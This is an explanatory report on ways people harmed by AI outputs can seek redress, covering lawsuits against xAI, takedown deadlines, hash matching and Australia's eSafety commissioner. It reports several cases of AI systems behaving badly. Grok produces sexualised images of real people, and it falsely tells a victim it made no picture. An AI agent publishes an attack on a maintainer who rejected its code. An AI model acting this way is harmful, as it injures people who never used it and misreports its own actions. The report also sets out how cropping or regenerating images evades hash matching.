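# Recourse for people harmed by AI outputs: commissioners, tribunals, ombudsmen and compensation funds

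## What harms do AI outputs cause, and what can a harmed person ask for?

Recourse is any way for a person harmed by an artificial intelligence (AI) system to have content removed or a decision changed, or to get an explanation or money. The harm comes from an AI output, meaning anything the system produces that can affect a person, such as text, an image, advice, a score, a decision or an action. Courts hear such cases under general law. Many countries also have commissioners, tribunals, ombudsmen and compensation funds, which deal with complaints without a full trial. Governments created most of these bodies to handle other problems, such as disputes with banks or injuries at work.

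AI regulation has concentrated on prevention. The European Union's AI Act, for example, consists largely of duties that companies must meet before they put a high-risk system on the market, such as risk management and technical documentation. The first draft in 2021 gave affected people no right to complain, but legislators later added a right to complain to a market regulator and a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

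### Five kinds of harm

A synthetic intimate image is a sexual or nude image of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. On 2 January 2026 a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on the social network X. The next morning she found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini at another user's request. Her lawyers at Berger Montague gave this account in the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) they filed against xAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the New Year, as Fortune (2026) reported. The New York Times made a more cautious count of 1.8 million over nine days.

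False statements about a person can harm them before they hear of the statements. In December 2025 a First Nation near Halifax, Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because a Google "AI Overview", a summary that Google's AI writes in response to a search, had wrongly identified him as a sex offender. The First Nation later apologised publicly, and MacIsaac sued Google, according to rdnewsNOW's *Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac files lawsuit against Google* (2026). He is claiming $1.5 million. According to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*, one ground of his claim is "foreseeable republication", the argument that Google should be liable when other people repeat the falsehood because it could have expected them to.

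Wrong or dangerous advice harms the user who relies on it. The user may lose a few hundred dollars, as when Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares to a passenger. The advice may also put the user's health at risk. Tessa, a US National Eating Disorders Association chatbot for people seeking help, gave one user weight-loss tips. When she described the exchange on Instagram, an executive of the association accused her of lying, but later deleted and retracted the comment.

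Automated decisions, made wholly or partly by software, determine whether someone gets a job, a loan or a benefit, or whether they owe the state money, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the company. Each rejection looked ordinary to the applicant, and the age discrimination became visible only when someone compared the cases.

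The newest harm comes from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when they take actions that the person affected never requested. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library, after he rejected its code. When Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), on The Shamblog, nobody knew whose agent it was.

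Of these people, only those who took bad advice were using the system that harmed them. The woman in South Carolina had an X account but had asked Grok for nothing, and MacIsaac and Shambaugh were not users at all. Customers can rely on consumer law and the contract, but anyone else needs another legal ground, such as privacy, defamation or negligence, or an institution that does not require one.

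### Who may be responsible

Several parties can be involved in one output. The provider is the company that develops the AI system or offers it under its own name. The deployer is an organisation, such as an employer or benefits agency, that uses the system on others. The platform is the online service that hosts or spreads what people post, and the user is the person who made the output or posted it.

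A case that three Tennessee teenagers began in March 2026 shows how roles can be split among several parties. According to their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), a man, since arrested, used a phone app that drew on xAI's technology to turn real photographs of the girls into sexual images and videos. He then traded these on Discord, Telegram and the file-sharing service Mega for sexual material showing other children. In July the plaintiffs added a second provider, Stability AI, alleging that the app also relied on its image tools, as Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reported. The case therefore involves a user, an app, three platforms and two model providers, and the plaintiffs are suing the providers. Nobody in the case is a deployer, because no organisation was using the system on the girls.

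xAI's position is that the fault lies with the user. In a statement quoted by Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, the company called making such material a serious crime and wanted the individuals who do it prosecuted. It has also acted on this view. In July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, for breaking its terms of service, as Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, reported. Those terms contain an indemnity clause: the user agrees to cover xAI's costs from any claim that arises from the user's outputs, including claims of privacy violation. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* printed the clause and objected that xAI had left its own part, building and promoting the tool, out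 of the complaint. The objection carries some weight because it comes from a writer who generally thinks that users, and not platforms, should be liable for what users do. The clause is in any case a bargain between xAI and its customer. A victim never agreed to it, and it does not stop her from suing xAI.

The plaintiffs and the state governments counter that the provider made choices of its own. Berger Montague lists safeguards it considers standard in the industry: filtering sexual content out of the training data, blocking suspicious requests, and running a classifier over each finished image before anyone sees it. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, who sued in November 2026, said of the companies that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Perhaps the most telling evidence concerns another plaintiff in the Tennessee case, Jane Doe 4, whose stepfather used Grok on a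 childhood photograph of her. According to her lawyer, investigators told her that he had picked Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other models. If so, a stricter product would have made the abuse harder.

Stability AI is in a different position because anyone can download its open-weight models and remove their restrictions, and the company generally does not see what people ask for. The plaintiffs argue that it could act earlier, during training. In 2022 it filtered sexual content out of the training data for one version of its image generator, and they allege that it chose not to restrict more recent releases in the same way. Stability AI says that it has "implemented robust safeguards".

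Recourse therefore depends largely on who could have prevented the output, and several parties may have been able to. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE used knife law as an example in her evidence to the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). The law bans the manufacture of some knives, restricts the sale of others, and punishes people who threaten or injure anyone with them. Punishing misuse does not make the rules on manufacture and sale unnecessary. The barrister Louise Hooper told the same committee that deployers should not have to bear risks that companies further up the supply chain created and never properly explained.

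### What a victim may want

Removal, or takedown, means deleting content from a service or blocking access to it, which only someone who controls a copy can do. The South Carolina woman reported the picture to X almost as soon as she found it, and X refused to take it down. She kept reporting it several times a day, and X removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. To do better, a recourse body would need authority over the platform and would have to act quickly. It would not need to decide who was at fault or what the injury is worth. It could not remove copies that viewers had saved.

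Correction or reversal is the remedy for a wrong decision and often for a false statement. In 2020, British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned to school pupils and went back to teachers' assessments, though this could not restore the opportunities that some pupils had lost in the meantime. Whoever orders a reversal must have power over the decision-maker and know the rules of the field well enough to tell what the right decision was. Deleting one copy of a false AI summary is not enough, because the system may generate the same falsehood again at the next search.

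Some victims want to know why the system decided as it did or who was behind the output, which calls for a power to compel disclosure. Jane Doe 4's stepfather made about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph taken when she was about 11. She and her fellow plaintiffs allege that xAI sent one report to the US clearing house for such material, without any of the abusive images, and did not hand over the suspect's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) although officials asked for it several times. Asking the AI system is no substitute for a power to compel disclosure. When the South Carolina woman complained to Grok, it replied that it had not made the picture and had no image tools.

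Compensation requires more groundwork than any other remedy, because someone has to establish a loss, connect it to the AI output, and find a person who must pay or a fund that will. The South Carolina woman lost about five hours of unpaid work, and her lawyers also claim for distress, damage to her reputation and loss of privacy.

Victims also ask for the harm not to happen again. International human rights law counts guarantees against repetition as a form of remedy, together with restitution, compensation, rehabilitation and "satisfaction", such as a public apology. Public authorities tend to press for prevention first. *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, from the Maryland Attorney General's Office, reports that a group of attorneys general asked how xAI would stop Grok from producing such images, eliminate the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users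 control whether Grok may edit their content. The list does not include payment to the people pictured.

### The lawsuit as default

An ordinary lawsuit needs no new institution, and anyone with a legal claim can bring one. A court can in principle grant every remedy above: it can forbid conduct, set aside a public body's decision, order a party to disclose documents, and award damages. Lawsuits therefore remain the default wherever a legislature has provided nothing else, but they work badly for most people harmed by AI outputs.

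Cost is the most obvious obstacle to suing. Berger Montague concede that each woman's loss is small compared with the cost of suing xAI alone. One of the statutes they rely on, California's right-of-publicity law, guarantees a successful claimant at least $750, which a few hours of a lawyer's time would use up. Their solution is a class action, in which one person sues for everyone in the same position, but a judge has to approve the class first. In Britain, people usually challenge public bodies through judicial review, where a court checks whether a decision was lawful. Lefley told the committee that police use of facial recognition had led to only one such case, and attributed this to the time and money involved.

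Lawsuits can also be slow. Berger Montague filed its case against xAI on 23 January 2026, and the next eight months went to disputes over the plaintiffs' anonymity and where they could sue. In July the judge refused to make the plaintiffs reveal their names, finding their fears of retaliation reasonable (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In late September the judge declined to pause the case or transfer it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

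The dispute over Texas arose from X's terms, which have directed users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024. xAI said that three of the plaintiffs had clicked "Got it" on a notice of updated terms. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). People who sue over AI outputs may be sued themselves. xAI countersued Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, for breaking the same kind of clause after she sued in New York over sexualised images of herself. It was still arguing in Texas that its suit should proceed when Law360 published *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

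Sometimes a harmed person cannot identify a defendant, or the defendant is in another country. Shambaugh could not at first have named anyone to sue. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued xAI in London in June 2026 under data protection and privacy law. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reported that she has since asked for an order barring Grok from generating sexualised images of her. But xAI is an American company, and if she won the order she would still have to enforce it.

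Evidence may be the hardest obstacle, because the claimant normally has to prove the disputed facts while the other side holds the records. Teachers in Houston who suspected that a scoring algorithm had marked them down unfairly could not check, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. Hooper urged the committee not to accept secrecy as an excuse, since commercial courts already deal with confidential material in side hearings. Lefley pointed to an earlier problem, that someone who does not know a public body used AI has no reason to complain.

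### Four institutions

A commissioner is a public official who receives complaints and can order platforms or posters to act. A tribunal decides disputes as a court does, but with simpler procedures, and its orders are binding. An ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints free of charge and recommends a remedy or, in some schemes, imposes one. A compensation fund pays eligible victims without requiring them to win a case. Many funds are no-fault, meaning they pay without proof that anyone acted wrongly. The table compares the usual form of each with that of a court, though details vary by country.

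| | Who may complain | What it can order | How much proof it needs | How fast it acts | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Anyone with a legal claim | Removal, reversal, disclosure, damages | The claimant proves each disputed fact | Months to years | Largely the parties |
| **Commissioner** | The person targeted, or someone acting for them | Removal, with penalties for refusal | That the content exists and the statute covers it | Days | The state, sometimes through a levy on industry |
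| **Tribunal** | A party to a dispute of a kind the tribunal may hear | Payment, often up to a limit; some other orders | The claimant proves the case, under looser rules of evidence | Months | The state, with small fees from the parties |
| **Ombudsman** | A customer or citizen who has usually complained to the organisation first | Reversal, apology or payment, often only as a recommendation | An account of what happened; the ombudsman collects the records | Months | The state, or the organisations it oversees |
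| **Compensation fund** | Anyone who meets the eligibility rules | Payment only, often on a fixed scale | Eligibility and injury, usually without fault | Depends on the number of claims | Taxpayers, an industry levy or the wrongdoer |

How much proof each body needs depends on its powers. A commissioner can act on little evidence because a mistaken takedown is usually easy to undo, and a fund can do so because it accuses nobody. A tribunal that makes one party pay another has to be surer of its facts. The trade-off is that a lighter procedure offers a narrower remedy. The South Carolina woman could have gone to a commissioner about the picture if her state had one, but she would have had to seek her lost wages elsewhere.

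## How quickly must harmful content come down?

The longer a picture stays up, the less its removal helps, because each new viewer can save and repost it. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform avoids liability for infringing material that users post if it removes the material promptly after a notice. For years no federal law gave platforms a similar reason to remove synthetic intimate images, so victims depended on each company's own policy.

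In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours. After three weeks it had removed none of the other 25. The study is small and covers one platform, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Many victims could not have used the copyright route, since copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph.

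X was still applying its own policy unreliably in January 2026, when it at first refused to remove the South Carolina woman's picture. The audit describes the position before May 2026, when X also became subject to a legal deadline for removing intimate images.

### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. This ban applied as soon as the president signed the Act. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images on request. Congress gave them a year to prepare, and the duty took effect on 19 May 2026.

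The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, and to sites that publish non-consensual intimate images as a business. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are sites that mostly publish material they select themselves and have a comments section only as a secondary feature.

The person shown in the image, or someone she authorises, can file a request. It must include a physical or electronic signature, enough information for the platform to find the image, a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, and contact details. She does not have to prove that the picture is fake, identify whoever posted it, or swear an oath. She also doesn't need an account on the platform, according to guidance for businesses from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that enforces the removal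 duty.

Once a valid request arrives, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies, without the victim having to report each one. How hard a platform must look is not yet settled. The law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), calls "reasonable efforts" unclear and advises clients to record every search they make.

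The Act's definition of an intimate image leaves out much of what Grok produced. Congress borrowed the definition from a 2022 statute, which covers exposed genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, and sexual acts. Grok showed the South Carolina woman in a revealing bikini. Even if the Act had already been in force, it probably would not have required X to remove that picture.

A platform that breaks the rules risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 could face about $5.3 million in penalties. The government would collect the money, and the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform for missing the deadline. However, a criminal court that convicts the person who published the image must order that person to pay the victim restitution.

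The statute penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform could argue that one miss among thousands of prompt removals is not a violation. This standard is more lenient than the law firm Reed Smith suggests. The firm thinks violations will be easy to prove because one complaint showing a valid request and an image that is still online would be enough.

So far the FTC has mostly sent letters. Before the deadline its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the law. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to submit them. A day later the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies that run "nudify" tools, which digitally undress people in photographs, that they appeared to have no process for such requests. It added that it had made no formal finding against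 them.

In September the FTC was still inviting complaints, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act. Its October case against a company called Digital Forensics involved a different wrong. The FTC (2026) says the company misled victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. Prosecutors have moved faster with the criminal half of the Act. The US Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York had announced two arrests by mid-June.

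### Deadlines elsewhere

India has the shortest limits. Under rules in force since 20 February 2026, a platform has two hours after a complaint to remove non-consensual intimate imagery or a deepfake, down from 24, according to TelecomLive's *Just two hours* (2026). Other unlawful content must come down within three hours, cut from 36, once a court or the government has notified the platform, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Slashes Social Media Takedown Window to Three Hours*. The two-hour limit is therefore the one meant for victims, since the three-hour limit mostly serves the state. SCC Online (2026) lists defamation and contempt of court among the grounds for the three-hour limit.

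The United Kingdom set a 48-hour deadline in the Crime and Policing Act of 29 April 2026. As in the United States, the subject of the image or a representative makes the report. Unlike the American duty, the British one applies to search engines as well as to services that host users' posts, and it covers content that is "the same, or substantially the same" rather than only identical copies. It also has explicit exceptions. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that a provider need not act if it considers that the content is not an intimate image, or that the person reporting is neither its subject nor acting for them.

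The British duty requires "proportionate systems and processes" designed to meet the deadline, so Ofcom, the communications regulator, will judge a company's system more than its handling of one picture. The government has said that companies that fail could be fined up to 10% of global revenue or have their service blocked in the UK. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), defying an Ofcom decision ordering removal within 48 hours is also a criminal offence. The Act's provisions take effect in stages.

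The European Union's Digital Services Act sets no deadline in hours, but it requires platforms to decide on notices of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". A hosting service also loses its protection from liability if it knows of illegal content and does not act "expeditiously". South Korea's Telecommunications Business Act, as amended in 2020, similarly requires platforms to delete illegally filmed sexual material and sexual deepfakes without delay once someone reports them. The amendment followed the "Nth Room" case, in which men sold videos of coerced women and girls in Telegram chat rooms.

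| | Time limit for an intimate image | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| **India** | 2 hours | A complaint |
| **United States** | 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown or a representative |
| **United Kingdom** | 48 hours, once the duty is in force | A valid report from the person shown or a representative |
| **European Union** | No fixed number; "timely" and "expeditiously" | A notice from anyone, or the platform's own knowledge |
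| **South Korea** | "Without delay" under the 2020 amendment | A report or a request for deletion |

Singapore and Australia have 24-hour rules, which work through a commissioner.

### What an earlier deadline gains

The benefit of a short deadline depends on how quickly people look at the content. Suppose that views fall by half every *h* hours. After one such half-life, half of all the views the content will ever receive are still to come; after two, a quarter. Removal *T* hours after posting therefore prevents this share of the total:

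share prevented = 2^(−T/h)

In *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan tracked the views of posts on X, then called Twitter, and found that the median post had received half of its views after about 80 minutes. The table compares a post like that with content that has a half-life of a day, and with a page that people keep finding through search, which could plausibly have a half-life of a week.

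| Removal after | Half-life 80 minutes | Half-life one day | Half-life one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 hours** | 35% | 94% | 99% |
| **3 hours** | 21% | 92% | 99% |
| **24 hours** | almost none | 50% | 91% |
| **48 hours** | almost none | 25% | 82% |

By the time the 48-hour American and British limit expires, almost everyone who will see an ordinary post on X has seen it. For a page that gains views slowly, cutting the limit to three hours raises the share of views prevented only from 82% to 99%.

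The formula overstates the benefit of every deadline, because *T* runs from the moment of posting, while the legal deadline runs only from a report. The South Carolina woman found her picture the morning after she had posted the original. If twelve hours had passed, removing it as soon as she found it would have prevented only about 0.2% of the views of a typical post. India's two-hour deadline would then have helped her hardly more than America's 48-hour one.

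Views of real posts also decline less smoothly than the formula assumes. A repost starts a new viewing curve, and an intimate image may keep attracting viewers longer than an ordinary post. Both are reasons to remove a picture even after the first rush.

Where removal is slow, the main question is whether anyone removes the image at all. According to its *Key Issues Brief* (2026), eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent services 567 notifications about intimate images in roughly the second half of 2025. Of these, 75% led to removal, although the services had no legal duty to comply. Most of the failures involved pornography sites, especially those that collect leaked pictures, because many hide where they are hosted and give no contact address. Others run on bots that copy material from elsewhere, with no human moderator to receive a complaint.

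### Finding the copies

Hash matching automatically compares every upload with every reported image, which a platform's staff could not do themselves. It reduces each picture to a short digital fingerprint, the hash, and compares the fingerprints.

The simplest kind of hash, a cryptographic one, recognises only exact copies of a file. Changing one pixel changes the hash completely, so a platform that relied on this method would miss a picture that someone had saved again at lower quality. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes. One common method shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, then records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. This gives eight yes-or-no answers per row, or 64 in total. Resaving or slightly brightening the picture changes few of those answers. The platform counts how many answers differ between two pictures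 and treats the pictures as a match if the number is below a threshold it has chosen.

Victims can have an image hashed before it spreads. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets adults create the hash on their own devices and sends only the hash to participating platforms, so they never have to upload the picture. Take It Down, which shares its name with the Act, is an equivalent service for images of minors run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The FTC encourages platforms to share hashes with both services, but American law does not require them to.

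Altering the picture can stop a perceptual hash from matching it. A mirror image reverses every left-to-right comparison, and a heavy crop moves everything to a different square. A platform can raise the threshold to catch more altered copies, but it will also match more innocent pictures.

Regeneration is a harder problem because someone can give an AI tool the same photograph, ask for another pose, and get a new picture whose fingerprint may be no closer to the first than an unrelated photograph's. Hashing one of the roughly 7,000 files that Jane Doe 4's stepfather made would have caught copies of that file but not of the others. The British wording "substantially the same" might cover a cropped version, but it is unlikely to cover a new scene with the same face.

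Britain is nevertheless basing its system on hashes. According to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*, the government wants a victim to report an image once and have it removed across multiple platforms, with any later upload deleted automatically. The new Act lets ministers set up a register of intimate images and require providers to block the images on it. It also lets them appoint "trusted flaggers", who are authorised to report images and would help providers decide what counts as intimate.

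### Grok and the limits of removal

The Grok episode tested all of this at a much larger scale. X users began asking the chatbot to undress people in late December 2025, and Musk at first encouraged the trend. According to Techdirt, he had Grok put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and called the result "perfect". As reports spread that users were having Grok undress children, he warned that those users would "suffer consequences".

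The two published estimates of Grok's output work out at about 190 and 140 sexualised images a minute. At the higher rate, Grok would have produced 567 images in three minutes, equal to the number of notifications eSafety handled in about half a year.

Regulators opened investigations within weeks. In January eSafety began investigating whether Grok had produced child sexual exploitation material, in addition to an existing investigation of X. Ofcom investigated too, according to Digital Watch's *UK sets 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images*. Around 10 January Musk accused the British government of fascism, and X restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, dismissed the restriction as "monetising abuse".

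New powers came more slowly. The British government announced its 48-hour plan on 18 February, and Parliament passed it in April. The American removal duty, which Congress had adopted the year before, took effect almost five months after the images first appeared.

Even if regulators had acted faster, takedown would not have stopped the images. A removal request covers one image. The person who made it still has the photograph and the tool, and can produce a replacement that hash matching will not detect. The victim then has to find the new image and file again. When the provider also runs the platform, as xAI's group does with X, its tool can generate new images while it processes complaints about the old ones.

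Australia's eSafety Commissioner can seek the removal of a particular image of an adult, but its codes on unlawful material cover sexual images only if they involve child sexual exploitation. It therefore could not use the codes against a chatbot that undresses adults in images. Where the codes did apply, eSafety could act against the service itself. In September 2025 it formally warned the provider of two nudify services, which drew about 100,000 views a month from Australia, for lacking safeguards against the creation of child abuse images. The provider then withdrew certain services from the country.

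British law did not cover chatbots that only talk to their own user, do not search several websites and do not generate pornography. The new Act lets ministers extend the rules to them.

Governments have also started to regulate the tools that generate harmful content. India requires providers of AI tools to use reasonable technical measures, such as automated filters, to stop users from making non-consensual intimate images. The UK has made it an offence to make, supply or offer a tool designed to produce them. An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans nudifier apps, reportedly from December 2026 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026).

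Minnesota also banned nudify apps, and xAI sued in July 2026 to overturn the law, arguing that it violates free speech. Techdirt thinks people should shun these apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Such bans are hard to draft because a general image editor can do what a nudify app does, so a ban broad enough to cover Grok may also cover software with mostly harmless uses.

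### Taking down too much

Critics of the Take It Down Act worry that people will use it to remove lawful content. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the notice system may cover more content than the Act's criminal provisions and will cause trouble for any service that hosts other people's material. False reports might target consensual adult work, news photographs or political satire. President Trump lent some support to this worry in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because of how people treated him online.

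The incentives favour removal. The Act protects a platform from liability for taking material down in good faith where the facts make an unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Keeping the image up risks the $53,088 penalty. If a post were worth one dollar to the platform and the FTC penalised every mistake, the platform would do better to remove the post whenever it saw more than about one chance in 53,000 that the report was valid. The FTC will not catch every mistake, so the real threshold is higher, but it is still low.

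Copyright law has safeguards that the Take It Down Act lacks. A user who thinks a copyright notice was mistaken can send a counter-notice, and the platform then puts the material back after about two weeks unless the claimant sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a false copyright claim can be liable for damages. The Act provides no counter-notice and no specific penalty for a false request, and posters can appeal only if the platform lets them.

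Supporters of fast takedowns can reply that a platform can easily restore a post it removed by mistake, but nobody can recall an intimate image that has spread. Copyright law's counter-notice process would also work badly in these cases, because it would put the image back online unless the victim sued within days, possibly under her own name.

The category is also fairly narrow. A moderator can usually see whether a picture shows nudity, though not whether the person shown agreed to its publication. The request includes a signature and contact details, which should deter some people from misusing the process.

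These replies work best for a private person's nude image and worst for a picture whose publication is in dispute. As a middle course, the platform could remove the image at once, tell the poster, and let the poster challenge the decision while the image stays down. EU law already requires platforms to give reasons for a removal and to handle the poster's complaint, and it lets them stop processing notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones. In Britain, ministers can require reports to include further evidence or declarations if people abuse the system. Such safeguards matter more as hash sharing grows, because one false report could otherwise get a lawful picture removed from many services at once.

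Extending a two-day rule to false statements would be much riskier, because a moderator cannot tell whether a sentence is true just by reading it. Many complaints would also fail a legal test. Between July 2025 and January 2026, eSafety received 3,073 complaints of abuse aimed at adults, and only 2% met the threshold in Australian law. The most common reason for falling short was that the material was merely defamatory, which accounted for 1,147 complaints in six months. Under a rule like the American one, which penalises platforms for leaving content up and protects them when they take it down, platforms would have had good reason to remove most of that material without reading it.

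## What can an online safety commissioner do for a victim?

A commissioner gives a victim someone other than the platform to turn to. She can complain for free, without a lawyer and without knowing who posted the material. The commissioner can have material taken down and can seek penalties against anyone who refuses, but cannot order anyone to pay her. Australia has had such an office since 2015, at first only for children, and Singapore opened one in June 2026.

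Australia's commissioner, eSafety, works under the Online Safety Act 2021. Many of the people it could help have never heard of it. In a survey of 1,920 people in April 2025, 38% of Australians aged 16 and over recognised eSafety when given its name and role, according to ACMA and eSafety's *Annual report 2024–25*. (ACMA, the communications regulator, supplies eSafety's staff, and the two report jointly.)

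### From complaint to penalty

eSafety runs four complaint schemes, which cover intimate images shared without consent, cyberbullying of children, cyber-abuse of adults, and illegal content such as child abuse material. In a statement about apps that make fake nudes, eSafety (2025) encouraged victims of deepfakes to use the intimate-image scheme. Australia's definition of an intimate image includes fakes, as the American one does. It also includes pictures of someone without religious or cultural clothing that she always wears in public, so it could cover a photograph from which an AI tool has removed a headscarf.

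The victim fills in a form on eSafety's website and gives the web address of the intimate image. She can go to eSafety straight away. A target of adult cyber-abuse or child cyberbullying must first complain to the platform and wait 48 hours before eSafety can order removal. An investigator then checks whether the complaint meets the legal threshold, which is low for intimate images because nobody has to show that the poster meant harm. A person who agreed to the posting and later changed her mind can send an objection notice instead of a complaint.

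eSafety's next step is usually informal. It contacts the platform directly or sends a "complaint notification", which alerts the platform to the picture without ordering it to do anything. Platforms' own rules generally forbid such pictures, so many remove them at this point.

If the picture stays up, eSafety can issue a removal notice to the platform, the person who posted it, or the company that hosts the site. The recipient must take all reasonable steps to remove the picture within 24 hours. Under the Act, the maximum penalty for ignoring a notice is 500 penalty units. At the rate of A$330 a unit that applies from November 2024, that is A$165,000 for a person and five times as much, A$825,000, for a company. eSafety can also give the poster a remedial direction, which is an order to take specific steps such as deleting the picture and not posting it again.

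### What the success rate counts

In the year to June 2025, eSafety received 6,596 reports of image-based abuse, made up of 6,279 complaints and 317 objection notices. ACMA and eSafety reported a 96.2% success rate in cases where eSafety finalised action. In a July 2026 statement on sexual extortion, eSafety claimed a 98% success rate in getting intimate content taken down.

eSafety counts remedial directions and police referrals as successes, as well as removals, so a case can be recorded as a success while the picture is still online. The success rate also leaves out every case in which eSafety did not finalise any action. ACMA and eSafety do not say how many intimate image cases the rate is based on, but they do for child cyberbullying, where eSafety received 3,406 complaints and claimed success in 766 of 848 cases, or 90.3%. In three-quarters of the complaints, eSafety never contacted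 a platform, sometimes because the material fell short of the threshold and sometimes because the material was already gone.

In 2,852 complaints about intimate images, 48% of the total, someone was threatening to share a picture unless the victim gave in to a demand. Only 472 were categorized as images posted online. If the picture hasn't been posted, there may be nothing to take down, and the useful help is a police referral or advice on dealing with the blackmailer.

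This probably explains why the 96.2% is so much higher than eSafety's figure for the second half of 2025, when 75% of its notifications about intimate images led to removal. The 75% is the better guide for a victim whose picture is already online, because it measures how often platforms and sites removed images after eSafety contacted them. Her chances are better than that on a large social network and worse on a site that collects leaked nudes.

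AI fakes made up a small part of the workload. eSafety recorded 52 complaints in 2024–25 as "digitally altered intimate images", under 1% of the total. The true number may be higher, because investigators may have logged convincing fakes as images posted online. The year also ended six months before the Grok episode, so the figure excludes any complaints that followed it.

Formal orders are rare. A table that eSafety released under freedom-of-information law covers July 2021 to December 2025. In that time, eSafety received 32,133 complaints about intimate images, of which 25,239 were valid and met the threshold. It sent 10,237 informal notifications and issued 22 removal notices, about one for every 465 notifications. Eight of the notices went to platforms, two to people who had posted images, and 12 to hosting companies. No platform received a notice after June 2023.

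The main text of eSafety's 2024–25 annual report says it needed no formal notices about intimate images, but an appendix lists one removal notice to a hosting company and one remedial direction. The removal notice fits eSafety's general pattern of using formal powers only for sites it cannot reach any other way.

One explanation for these numbers is that platforms comply because they could be issued a notice. Another is that they would remove nearly all of this material anyway if someone they took seriously pointed it out. In a 2024 audit by Li and colleagues, X left up all the fake nudes reported under its own policy, but platforms seem to respond differently to a message from a regulator. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the possible penalty and how much from the message reaching a person who reads it, but either way, somebody acts on the victim's complaint.

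### Abuse that is not an intimate image

The other schemes help far fewer of the people who use them. The table shows what eSafety's freedom-of-information figures give for 2024–25.

| | Intimate images | Child cyberbullying | Adult cyber-abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complaints received** | 6,279 | 3,406 | 3,642 |
| **Valid complaints** | 5,655 | 3,173 | 3,407 |
| **Valid complaints that met the threshold** | 4,636 (82%) | 1,389 (44%) | 123 (4%) |
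| **Informal notifications** | 775 | 806 | 219 |
| **Removal notices** | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The ACMA and eSafety annual report says about 10% of adult cyber-abuse complaints met the threshold, but the table's figures, 123 of 3,407, give 3.6%. The table is probably more reliable because it gives counts, while the annual report gives only an approximate percentage. On either figure, about nine in ten or more complaints did not meet the threshold.

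They fall short because the material must be intended to cause serious harm, meaning something worse than ordinary distress, and an ordinary reasonable person would have to regard it as menacing, harassing or offensive in all the circumstances. eSafety says the bar is high because adults should be more resilient than children. In March 2026 Senator Fatima Payman introduced a private bill to lower the bar, the *Online Safety Amendment (Broadening Adult Cyber Abuse Protections) Bill 2026* (Parliament of Australia, 2026). It was still before the Senate in May.

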